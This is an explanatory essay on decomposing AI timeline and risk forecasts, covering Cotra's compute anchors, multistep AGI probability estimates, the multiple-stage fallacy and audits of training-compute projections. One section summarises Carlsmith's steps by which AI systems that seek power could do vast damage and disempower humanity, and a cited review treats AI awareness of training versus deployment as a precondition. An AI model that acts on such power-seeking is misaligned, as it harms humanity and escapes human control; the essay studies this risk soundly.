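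The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the conclusion of Cotra's report came mainly from its assumption that Moore's law, the long-run fall in the price of computing, would continue. If it does, developers can eventually afford enough computing even to rerun evolution, and the details of the anchors matter little. Astral Codex Ten replies that every forecast has background assumptions. Developers now also seem likely to reach the milestone before Moore's law fails, so this assumption mattered less than nostalgebraist thought.

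The broader point that a long model can rest on one or two numbers holds up well. Even a huge error in the evolution anchor barely moves Cotra's median, whereas the superforecasters' growth rates moved it by about 40 years. Nostalgebraist also said in passing that readers should distrust the algorithmic forecast, which turned out to be Cotra's largest error. Readers should therefore check which inputs matter and how much evidence supports each.

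### The 2026 argument over averaging

Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten concludes that the forecast's structure held up but one parameter was wrong. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more compute, and improvements in method have been measurable as multiples of compute. He counts only two breaks in the trends, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in the length of tasks AI could complete around 2024. He also reads Yudkowsky as saying that AI would come before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because something replaced it, and thinks the first has happened.

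A critical reply argues that averaging the anchors doesn't help if the process that produced the estimates isn't grounded in reality. It accepts that averaging reduces noise when several sound methods estimate the same thing, such as two ways of measuring how well malaria nets work. Its example of a flawed process is an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth after giving some weight to the return of Christ at one extreme and the arrival of aliens at the other. The extremes cancel, but a minister would have good reason to distrust the rest of the forecast.

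The lowest anchors can be tested, so the argument is too strong if it means that none can. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, the largest run of 2025 was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is ten times the lifetime anchor's median, and transformative AI has not arrived. But ruling out a low anchor doesn't support the higher ones, and the forecast's median depends mainly on the medium-horizon anchor.

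Alexander thinks METR's time-horizon measurements have also made Cotra's horizons easier to judge. He cites a guess by the AI Futures team, a forecasting group, that serious self-improvement will need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months, which lies between Cotra's medium and long horizons. However, her horizon is the length of experience that one training example must cover, while METR's is the time a task takes a person, so progress on METR's measure doesn't show that training requirements follow Cotra's formula.

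The evidence therefore supports Alexander on how much compute would be available and his critics on how much would be needed. More effective compute has produced better AI, but nothing yet shows that the brain is a good guide to the amount required.

### Do hardware and algorithms multiply?

Even the supply side has a structural problem, because the concept of effective compute assumes that a better algorithm gives the same gain at every scale. *GATE* (2025), a paper presenting an economic model of AI automation, makes the same simplification and acknowledges that it hides differences between small and large training runs.

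Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption by training LSTMs and Transformers at a range of small sizes and extending the trends to the scale of real training runs.

| Comparison | How many times more compute the LSTM needed |
|---|---|
| Easier performance target, measured | 7.9 |
| Harder performance target, measured | 29 |
| Scale of 2017 training runs, extrapolated | 77 |
| Scale of 2023 training runs, extrapolated | 352 |

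The last figure is uncertain, because the steeper trend in Epoch AI's essay gave a gain of more than 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP. In both extrapolations, the gain grows with scale.

The experiment also shows that gains don't simply multiply. The product of the gains from each improvement tested alone was 21.7 times over the LSTM, but the improvements together gave 7.9 times. A forecaster who multiplied the separate results would have overestimated the combined gain by a factor of 2.7, even with no error in any of them.

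The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues compared a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models with two baselines. Algorithmic efficiency grew 63% a year relative to LSTMs but did not grow relative to ordinary Transformers, where the gain stayed at a factor of 2. Only progress beyond today's methods will shorten the wait from now on, and a trend measured against an old baseline can overstate that progress.

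Cotra's largest error may have been to apply a rate of progress measured at a fixed scale to training runs that were growing fast. Her source measured the compute needed to reach one fixed, easy target, and found a gain of 1.7 times a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress in language models at fixed data and size at about 1.6 times a year. The two figures come from different kinds of network, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that her source was roughly right about progress at a fixed scale. The problem is more than a bad parameter value, because no single value is right at every scale.

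Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer a deliberately extreme alternative. Write A for algorithmic efficiency, T for training compute and C for capability. The usual model is

C = A × T

and theirs is

C = min(A, T) × T

Here min means the smaller of the two, so better algorithms help only up to the level that training compute can exploit. While A is below T, the two formulas give identical results, so data from that period can't be used to distinguish them. If compute stops growing, the first formula predicts that progress will continue at the pace of algorithms, while the second predicts that it will stop once A catches up with T.

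Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason for doubt, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were working on large runs. If compute stopped growing, they might look for other kinds of algorithms. A forecaster can also repair the formula. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) accepts that much algorithmic progress depends on scale, and treats that progress as a steeper relationship between compute and performance.

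Finding algorithms takes compute too. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went mainly into experiments. If algorithms slow in proportion to experimental compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, a slowdown costs far more time. Take the illustrative rates of 0.7 OOM a year for training compute and 0.5 for algorithms, and a gap of 5.3 OOM:

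- At those rates, the gap closes in 4.4 years.
- If compute growth halves and algorithms are independent, it closes in 6.2 years.
- If compute growth halves and algorithms slow in proportion, it closes in 8.8 years.

It is unknown how far research labour could make up for scarce compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, which is above 1 if they can readily replace each other and 0 if adding one is useless without adding the other. Their first model gave 2.58. Their second model, which assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest models, gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

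The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on the formula. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute. A wrong but constant ratio would have little effect, but a changing one could invalidate both results.

### Compute spent on answering

Cotra's formula also treats training compute as the only compute that determines what an AI system can do. From 2024, developers released reasoning models, whose abilities also depend on the compute they use while answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that such methods improve a model's abilities after training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was worth about a tenfold increase in training compute, with a much higher cost per answer.

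Astral Codex Ten considers this too small to explain much of Cotra's error. That is correct if it is treated as a one-off gain, because one order of magnitude equals about two and a half years of growth at Cotra's fastest rate and ten months at the measured rate. The critical reply counts it as the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about. It points out that GPT-5 used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Training compute had therefore become a poorer guide to progress.

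How much the omission matters depends on whether the gain continues. Developers pay for training once but for reasoning every time someone uses the model, so a long enough answer can cost more than hiring a person. This cost limits the gain less on valuable tasks, such as AI research, than on everyday ones. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run its own coding models grew 100-fold in six months in 2026. They treat this compute as a separate input to algorithmic progress, and found no public data on how much laboratories spend on it.

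### Why wider error bars don't cover a missing factor

Suppose that the true answer depends on the listed factors and on one that the forecaster left out. In logs,

log of the true answer = sum of the listed factors' logs + m

where m is the missing factor's log. Widening the listed factors' error bars spreads the forecast further around the same centre, but m moves the truth away from that centre. In the earlier example of five independent factors, the product's 90% interval reached 12 times either way. If the missing factor is 10, that interval contains the truth only about 54% of the time.

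Widening the interval to a factor of about 70 in either direction would restore 90% coverage. But to choose that width, the forecaster would need to know that the missing factor is about 10, and could then include it in the estimate instead. If the factor grows every year, as compute spent on reasoning might, a width that is right for one date will be too narrow for later ones.

Widening the input ranges also can't produce outcomes that the formula doesn't allow. In Cotra's model, there is no progress in a year when training compute and training algorithms stay the same, whatever values the inputs take. But a developer could improve results that year by letting the same model reason for longer. Alexander thinks a formal sensitivity analysis, which varies each input to see how much the answer changes, would have flagged the algorithmic estimate. The analysis would still have missed reasoning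 time, because the formula has no input for it.

Cotra placed all of her 10% for "none of these" above the evolution anchor, so she set aside no probability for an unforeseen method that needs little compute. Giving such a method an equal 10% and shrinking the other weights to fit would lower the median compute requirement in the simplified mixture by about 0.7 OOM, which would bring the median date forward by roughly two years at her growth rates. The chance of affordable transformative AI by 2030 would rise from 8% to at most about 17%, though the median date would still be far too late on current views.

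Error bars based on the total errors of past forecasts, like Shlyakhter's for energy projections, partly cover missing factors, because those errors include the effects of whatever the earlier forecasters left out. Forecasters of transformative AI have no such record of past errors.

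## Can the chance of advanced AI be found by multiplying the chances of each step?

Cotra's model multiplied quantities. A forecaster can also multiply probabilities, by listing the events that must all happen before advanced AI arrives and giving each one a chance. For three events A, B and C, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, the chance that an event happens given that the earlier ones have. The multiplication rule is exact, so disputes about the method are over the numbers people put into it and whether every event on the list is necessary.

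### Ten steps to 0.4%

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the chances of each step. The contest's judges had put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%. Ari Allyn-Feuer led AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI.

The essay's milestone is demanding. AI must be able to do nearly all valuable human work for $25 an hour or less, with robot bodies where needed, and already be doing so on a large scale. Superhuman AI that cost more would not count.

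| Step, assuming the earlier ones succeed | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% | Not necessary |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots reach large scale | 60% | 90% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation causes no fatal delay | 70% | 90% |
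| AI itself causes no fatal delay | 90% | 95% |
| War causes no fatal delay | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics cause no fatal delay | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression causes no fatal delay | 95% | 98% |
| All steps | 0.4% | 41% |

The paper includes a 2100 column to answer the objection that multiplying this many probabilities always gives a tiny number. For 2043, the five technical steps multiply to 1.1%, and accounting for five possible delays reduces that to 0.4%.

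The running-cost step has the lowest probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's central value. Running that much computation on 2023 chips would have cost about $1 million an hour, so costs had to fall by about five orders of magnitude. They treated ten outcomes for the compute AGI would need as equally likely, from 1/100,000 of the brain's to 100,000 times as much. They estimated a 48% chance that chips would deliver at least 100 times as much computation per dollar, then combined the distributions for compute needs and chip improvement in a grid.

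The 16% depends on a rounding decision, because it excludes combinations that come out at almost exactly $25 an hour. Those combinations have a total probability of about 10%. Counting them as successes would raise the 16% to about 25% and the final answer from 0.4% to 0.6%.

### How the steps look in 2026

No step has been settled, but the evidence on several has changed. For the algorithms step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders relied on slow progress in tasks such as driving, and said that GPT models had little ability to plan, reflect or search. Developers have since released reasoning models, and Waymo sells driverless taxi rides in several American cities, though Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had said that commercial success for self-driving cars this decade would not surprise them. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median date from late 2029 to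 mid-2028 for AI that is worth more to a leading developer than all its human software engineers. Although that is only a forecast, the 60% estimate for the algorithms step now looks low.

The evidence on running costs is mixed. They expected computation per dollar to improve about 38-fold in 15 years. Epoch AI has measured a 1.49-fold yearly gain since 2023, which would give about 400-fold over 15 years, although that trend is short. Even a guaranteed 1,000-fold gain would raise the 16% to only 30%, because the grid is so uncertain about how much compute AGI needs. Their estimate of that compute also looks doubtful because AI already matches people on many image-recognition tests with far less computation than their figure implies for the visual parts of the brain.

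Chip supply has grown much faster than the essay assumed. It described 50% yearly growth in Nvidia's data-centre revenue, then about $16 billion a year, as "blistering". Two years of such growth would have raised that revenue to $36 billion a year, but Nvidia reported $115 billion for the year to January 2025. Robot production remains far below the roughly 40 million a year that the essay's scenario requires. No war, pandemic, depression or law has stopped AI development since 2023, but those risks run until 2043.

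They also cited Anthropic's 2023 valuation of $4.1 billion as evidence that informed investors did not expect AGI by 2043. They calculated that a 10% chance of capturing a tenth of AGI's output for ten years would be worth $10 trillion. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The first day of trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, more than 400 times the 2023 figure (Associated Press, "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever", November 2026). Investors may be paying for ordinary profits rather than AGI, but the argument can no longer rely on a low valuation.

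### Nate Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky thinks nobody should forecast this way. The page *Multiple stage fallacy* explains his objection using the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%.

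By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets, where people bet on events, gave Trump a 75% chance. Trump won the nomination, and Silver admitted that "we basically got the Republican race wrong" (Business Insider, *NATE SILVER*).

One of the three habits Yudkowsky blames is giving unconditional chances where the formula calls for conditional ones. For the last two stages, Silver probably pictured the candidate as he stood in August 2015, not one who had already won the first four. Knowing to use conditional chances is not enough, because people rarely change their minds as much over an imagined success as over a real one.

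People also leave out alternative routes and treat every stage as necessary. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the party convention, never took place.

Finally, people avoid giving probabilities near 1. The market's 75% required roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance at the convention, both of which would have sounded overconfident. If every stage gets a middling probability, a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by adding stages.

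Silver's forecast would still have been poor if he had corrected the late stages. With 50% for each of the first four stages and 75% for the last two together, it would have been 4.7%. Gizmodo's timeline of predictions shows that on the same August podcast, a BuzzFeed journalist put Trump's chances at 0% and one of Silver's colleagues joked that they were minus 10%. The chain of stages was therefore not the main reason that Silver underrated Trump.

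### Why ten steps at 60% can mean 0.6% or 30%

If a forecast has ten independent steps, each with a 60% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

Now suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. Each step has a 95% chance of success in the easy kind and a 25% chance in the hard kind, so its average chance is still 60%. The whole chain succeeds about 60% of the time in the easy kind and almost never in the hard kind, so its overall chance is about 30%. That is about 50 times the result of multiplying the 60% averages together.

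| Step | Chance on its own | Chance if all earlier steps succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 60% | 90% |
| 4 | 60% | 94% |
| 5 to 10 | 60% | 95% |

Each step that succeeds is evidence that the remaining steps are easy too, so the correct probability for each later step rises quickly. A forecaster who understands this but never assigns any step more than 80% gets an overall probability of 8% instead of 30%.

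Anyone who sees a 10% chance that each of the ten steps is 95% likely must put the overall chance at 6% or more. An overall estimate of 0.4% requires giving that possibility less than a 0.7% chance, which is hard to defend after the past three years of AI progress.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders adjusted for the objection. When they estimated chip production, they assumed that AGI already ran on about a thousandth of the brain's computation and that chips were 100 times better than in 2023. They also raised their estimate of the risk of war, because rival countries might feel threatened by a country close to AGI.

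Their treatment of delays is less convincing. They assumed that if AGI came by 2043, it would probably come in the last five years, when even a short delay would push it past 2043. But if all five technical steps succeed in time, the steps were probably easy, so AGI could arrive early enough to leave time to recover from a war or a recession. They acknowledge that readers who expect AGI within five or ten years should substantially lower their estimates of these risks.

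Several of the steps are also matters of degree, and success in one can make up for a shortfall in another. For example, very capable AI could work with clumsier robots. Requiring every step to succeed separately can therefore make the estimate too low. If five independent quantities have symmetrical distributions, their total has a 50% chance of being above its average, but the chance that all five are above their own averages is 1 in 32. The essay allows for such trade-offs between chip prices and compute needs, but not between most of the other steps.

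### The case for long chains

Long chains of independent events usually fail, and people who don't multiply the chances make the opposite mistake and overestimate the chance of success. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses this mistake. A burglar with a 90% chance of opening each of ten unrelated locks opens all ten only 35% of the time.

Leaving out a necessary step has the same effect as giving it a 100% chance. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had estimated only the algorithms step, their answer would have been 60%, which treats chips, power and robots as certain. Someone who gives a high chance of AGI based on an overall impression may be making the same assumption without noticing.

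The blogger Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), after Yudkowsky used one of Kaufman's posts as a bad example. Kaufman had estimated the odds that cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later) would work. He replied that his probabilities were conditional. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He also thinks that listing the steps counters the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how hard a project will be.

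Kaufman's best evidence comes from companies, which estimate what share of potential customers will buy something by multiplying the share who complete each step. He says this works much better than guessing the total. But companies can measure those shares on thousands of customers, and there is no comparable data on how often civilisations invent AGI. Kaufman also concedes that his first attempt went wrong because it had so many categories for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure.

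How a forecaster divides up the future can raise or lower the estimate. Ten independent routes to a disaster, each with a 10% chance, give a 65% chance that at least one happens. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list 20 ways for the world to miss their milestone and two ways to reach it, which would give a starting estimate of 9% if all were equally likely. They admit that a list with the numbers reversed would give 91%.

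### Carlsmith's six steps to catastrophe

Carlsmith, whose brain estimate Cotra used, applied the same method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) to estimate the chance that AI systems that seek power in unintended ways will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones happen | Chance |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation becomes feasible | 65% |
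| People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Versions that don't seek power are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Deployed systems seek power and do very large damage, such as over $1 trillion | 65% |
| This permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All steps | About 5% |

Carlsmith released the report in 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the steps can double the product. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives 10%, and few people could confidently say that 40% was right and 46% was wrong. The final figure is therefore uncertain by at least a factor of 2, even for someone who accepts every step.

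The result also depends on how the forecaster divides the problem into steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) treats an AI system's awareness of being an AI, and of whether it is in training or in use, as a separate precondition, while Carlsmith included a similar kind of awareness in his definition of the systems. A forecaster who added this awareness as its own step at 70%, without raising the probability of the feasibility step to compensate, would lower the result by 30%.

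The objection that some routes are missing applies less to Carlsmith's estimate than to the AGI essay, because he meant his 5% to cover only one route to catastrophe, not the total risk from AI.

### Research on splitting probabilities

In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) worked out how random error in the parts affects a recombined probability, and compared the resulting error with the error in a direct judgement. Random error is how much a person's answers would vary if they were asked the same question again.

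Splitting can reduce this scatter when the formula takes an average. A forecaster can estimate the chance of an event A by considering some related event B:

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B)

Suppose B has a 50% chance, A has a 70% chance if B happens and a 30% chance if it doesn't, and each of these three estimates has a random error of 10 percentage points. The errors partly cancel, so the combined estimate of A's chance has an error of about 8 points.

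*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports experiments in which this kind of splitting made students' answers more accurate and more consistent. But the students were using related events to refine a single probability, not multiplying the probabilities of a long list of necessary steps.

For a long chain, consistent estimates are weak evidence of accuracy. If someone repeatedly estimates ten steps at around 60%, with a random error of 10 points in each, the products will mostly fall between 0.4% and 1%. Those results look very consistent, but the right answer in the two-world example is 30%. A shared bias also compounds, so understating each of ten steps by a tenth of its value cuts the product to about a third of the correct value.

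## How accurate have forecasts of training compute been?

Forecasts of training compute can be checked within a few years, and their record is mixed. Extending the growth trend that OpenAI researchers measured in 2018 overestimated training compute by a factor of almost 300 within three years. A slower trend proposed in 2024 has so far stayed within a factor of 3 of the largest known run, but nobody knows the size of recent runs much more precisely than that.

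### Tenfold growth every year

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is growth of 11.5 times (1.06 OOM) a year. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, had used about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. The paper attributed some of the growth to chips getting faster for their price, but most of it to developers spending more to use more chips at once.

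They wrote that the trend could last several more years and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop soon, but they didn't publish a numerical forecast. The table extends the trend from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017.

| Model | FLOP on the 2018 trend | Estimated FLOP | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²³ | about 280 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 9 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ | about 4,000 |
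| Grok 4, 2025 | 3 × 10³¹ | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 50,000 |

Growth in training compute slowed almost immediately. According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. The trend implied nine doublings between AlphaGo Zero and the 2020 model, but compute doubled only about once.

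Forecasters could have seen that the trend would not last by separating growth in spending from improvements in hardware. OpenAI's researchers thought the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, and put the world's total hardware budget at $1 trillion a year. If chips gave a third more compute per dollar each year, spending had to grow about 8.6-fold a year to keep up the trend. Starting from $5 million, it would have passed $1 trillion in under six years. Within two months of OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that the trend would soon become unaffordable.

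The choice of models also mattered. Using the same counting methods, training compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022, a 4.3-fold increase per year. From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, the average increase was only 2.8-fold per year, because AlphaGo Zero was unusually large for its time. Epoch AI's estimate of 5-fold growth per year for language models starts in 2020, after the pause.

### Counting the OOMs

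In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast AI progress to the end of 2027 by adding up orders of magnitude. The forecast appeared in Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first in a series of essays. It has three headings:

| Source of progress | Pace | Gain over GPT-4 by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.5 OOM a year | 2 OOM very likely, 3 plausible |
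| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.5 OOM a year | 1 to 3 OOM, best guess 2 |
| "Unhobbling" | No exact figure | From chatbots to AI that works like a remote employee |

Unhobbling means giving a trained model better ways to use what it has learned, such as reasoning step by step or using software tools. Aschenbrenner found it hard to measure in units of compute, but thought it was roughly as important as each of the other two.

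Aschenbrenner forecast a combined gain of 3 to 6 orders of magnitude from compute and algorithms, with a best guess of about 5. Fully correlated errors in the two estimates would give that range, while independent errors would give about 3.4 to 5.6. He expected a gain of this size to produce a jump in ability like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and so concluded that AI might do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. The compute part of the forecast is the easiest to check.

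An independent audit in June 2025 compared new models with a line that starts at GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023) and rises by 0.5 OOM a year.

| Model | Distance from the line |
|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 3 | About 0.4 OOM above |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 0.24 OOM below |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 0.2 to 0.5 OOM below |
| Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, still in training | 0.76 OOM below |

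The comparison is harsh on the forecast, because Aschenbrenner was describing the largest runs, not every company's newest model. Grok 4, released a month after the audit, was about 0.2 OOM above the forecast line. It was still the largest known run in mid-2026, but by then the line had risen to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 0.25 OOM above Grok 4. The compute used in the largest known run therefore grew by 0.59 OOM a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4's release, or by 0.42 OOM a year from GPT-4 to mid-2026.

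Aschenbrenner also expected the largest training cluster to grow from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to a million in 2026 (an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). That implies about 300,000 in mid-2025. The audit found no training run on more than 150,000, a shortfall of at least 0.3 OOM. Epoch AI's later records show that the largest single data centre did reach 300,000 in mid-2025, and that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 0.52 OOM a year. By November 2026 the record was 1.5 million. A data centre can be much larger than any one training run inside it, so these records support the forecast of what companies would build more than the forecast of how they would use it.

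For algorithms, the audit multiplied cautious estimates of the gains from better training methods (1.5 times), mixture-of-experts designs (2 times) and better data (1.2 times) to get a total of 3.6 times. Its most optimistic estimates give about 11 times. It spread these gains over 15 months and got 0.4 to 0.8 OOM a year, in line with the forecast. But GPT-4 was 27 months old by then, and over 27 months the same gains come to 0.25 to 0.46 OOM a year, below the forecast. Neither calculation allows for overlap between the three gains.

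### Counting one gain twice

Orders of magnitude from separate categories can be added together only if each gain is counted once. Aschenbrenner draws a reasonable boundary. Improvements that produce a better base model for the same compute count as algorithmic efficiency, and improvements that get more out of a finished base model count as unhobbling. But the measurements don't always separate the two. The essay illustrates algorithmic progress with the cost of scoring 50% on a test of competition mathematics, which fell 1,000-fold in under two years. Some of that fall may come from step-by-step reasoning and extra training of finished models, which belong under unhobbling.

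The boundary between compute and unhobbling has the same problem. After the main phase of training, developers now use a lot of compute to train models to reason. If forecasters include that compute in the size of the run and also classify the resulting improvement as unhobbling, they count the gain twice.

Suppose each of three headings is correctly estimated at 0.5 OOM a year, but 0.2 OOM of the yearly gain is counted under two of them. The sum is then 1.5 OOM a year, but the true total is 1.3. After four years the forecast is 0.8 OOM too high, a factor of about 6. Unlike random errors in the three rates, double counting always makes progress look faster, so adding more headings tends to make the error worse.

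Converting test scores into compute adds another error. The audit described a rise from 15.6% to 71% on AIME, an American mathematics contest, as a 4.5-fold jump with no change in the compute used for the main training phase. But a ratio of scores isn't a multiple of compute, because scores can't exceed 100%. A model that scores 71% can raise its score by a factor of at most 1.4, however much better it becomes.

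### Four limits on a run in 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, takes as given that training compute grows about 4 times a year and examines whether physical limits would stop that growth. At that pace, the largest run would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated four limits separately.

| Limit | Largest run it would allow in 2030, FLOP |
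|---|---|
| Electric power, drawn from many sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (delays as chips exchange results) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Each limit comes from its own decomposition. For power, the central estimate goes roughly like this:

1. US data centres could have 90 GW of capacity by 2030, up from about 40 GW.
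2. Uses other than AI would take 60 GW, which leaves 30 GW for AI.
3. The best-supplied company might hold a third of that and use 80% of its share for one run, or about 8 GW.

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 GW, scaling up from the 27 MW that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B and allowing for more efficient chips, simpler arithmetic and longer runs. The estimate of power available for AI is the fragile step, because subtracting two large numbers magnifies their errors. If total capacity reached 80 GW instead of 90, an 11% miss, the power left for AI would fall by a third and the run would get only about 5 GW.

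### Why the smallest of several limits isn't like a product

A run has to fit within all four limits, so the smallest one sets its maximum size. This changes how the errors combine. Suppose each limit has the same median and a 90% interval of 1 OOM either way, and the errors are independent and lognormal.

| Quantity | Median, compared with one limit alone | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One limit | Same | 1 OOM below to 1 OOM above |
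| Smallest of two | 0.33 OOM lower | 1.2 below to 0.5 above |
| Smallest of four | 0.61 OOM lower | 1.4 below to 0.04 above |
| Product of four such factors | Not comparable | 2 OOM either way |

Unlike extra factors in a product, extra limits narrow the interval and move it down, because any one of them might turn out to be tight. A forecaster who takes the smallest of four median limits therefore gets an answer that is too high, by a factor of 4 in this example.

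Positive correlation doesn't move the median of a product, but it raises the median of the smallest of several limits, because the limits tend to be loose or tight together. In its simulation, Epoch AI gave the growth of chip production and of data-centre power a correlation of 0.5, reasoning that anyone who invests heavily in chips will invest in electricity too.

Using the smallest limit as the estimate also makes some errors harmless. Epoch AI's range for data is more than three orders of magnitude wide, but the data limit matters only if it falls below the limits on power and chips. Leaving out a limit, however, can only raise the estimate. Epoch AI deliberately left out one, whether investors would pay for such a run, and treated it as a separate question. It estimated that the hardware would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

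### The 2030 limits in 2026

The physical limits have so far proved looser than Epoch AI assumed. It thought single sites of 1 to 5 GW were likely by 2030, and by mid-2026 the largest already had about 1.1 GW. OpenAI expects its capacity to pass 10 GW in 2027. Epoch AI's central estimate for the best-supplied company's largest training run in 2030 was 8 GW, although OpenAI's total has to cover all its work, not just one run.

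Chip supply is also on course. The study's assumptions imply that the computing power of new chips would grow 2.9 times a year at most and 1.9 times at least, and Epoch AI has measured growth of 2.5 times a year since 2024. The study's central estimate for 2030 would require chips equivalent to almost 400 million H100s worldwide, about a quarter of which one developer could use in a single training run. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If that stock grew 2.5 times a year, it would reach 400 million in 2029.

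Money, which is not among the study's four limits, now looks like a closer limit than any of them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 finding that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow or raise money from investors for a time, but they can't keep raising larger and larger amounts without much higher revenue.

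A later projection, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), multiplies the usual factors of spending, chip performance per dollar and training time. Spending was the most uncertain of the three. For 2030, Epoch AI considered clusters costing $30 billion, $200 billion and $1 trillion, a spread of 1.5 OOM from spending alone. The researchers lowered the spending in the higher two scenarios after they added up the electricity needed for all the runs and found the total unreasonable, a check that multiplying the factors doesn't include.

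### How well anyone knows the size of a run

The scores above treat the compute of each run as known, but most of the figures are decomposition estimates themselves. If a developer publishes the size of the model and its training data, outsiders can use a simple rule:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Llama 4 Behemoth used 288 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

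According to the June 2025 audit, the true compute could be 2 to 6 times higher, or 1 to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because the rule leaves out other work such as updating the parameters and exchanging results between chips. The highest figure would move Behemoth from 0.76 OOM below Aschenbrenner's line to almost exactly on it. The higher figures are doubtful, because exchanging results takes time but very little arithmetic. They would also make the comparison unfair unless GPT-4's figure included the same extras. GPT-4's figure is consistent with a leaked report that OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, if the chips achieved a third of their peak speed. That third counts only useful arithmetic.

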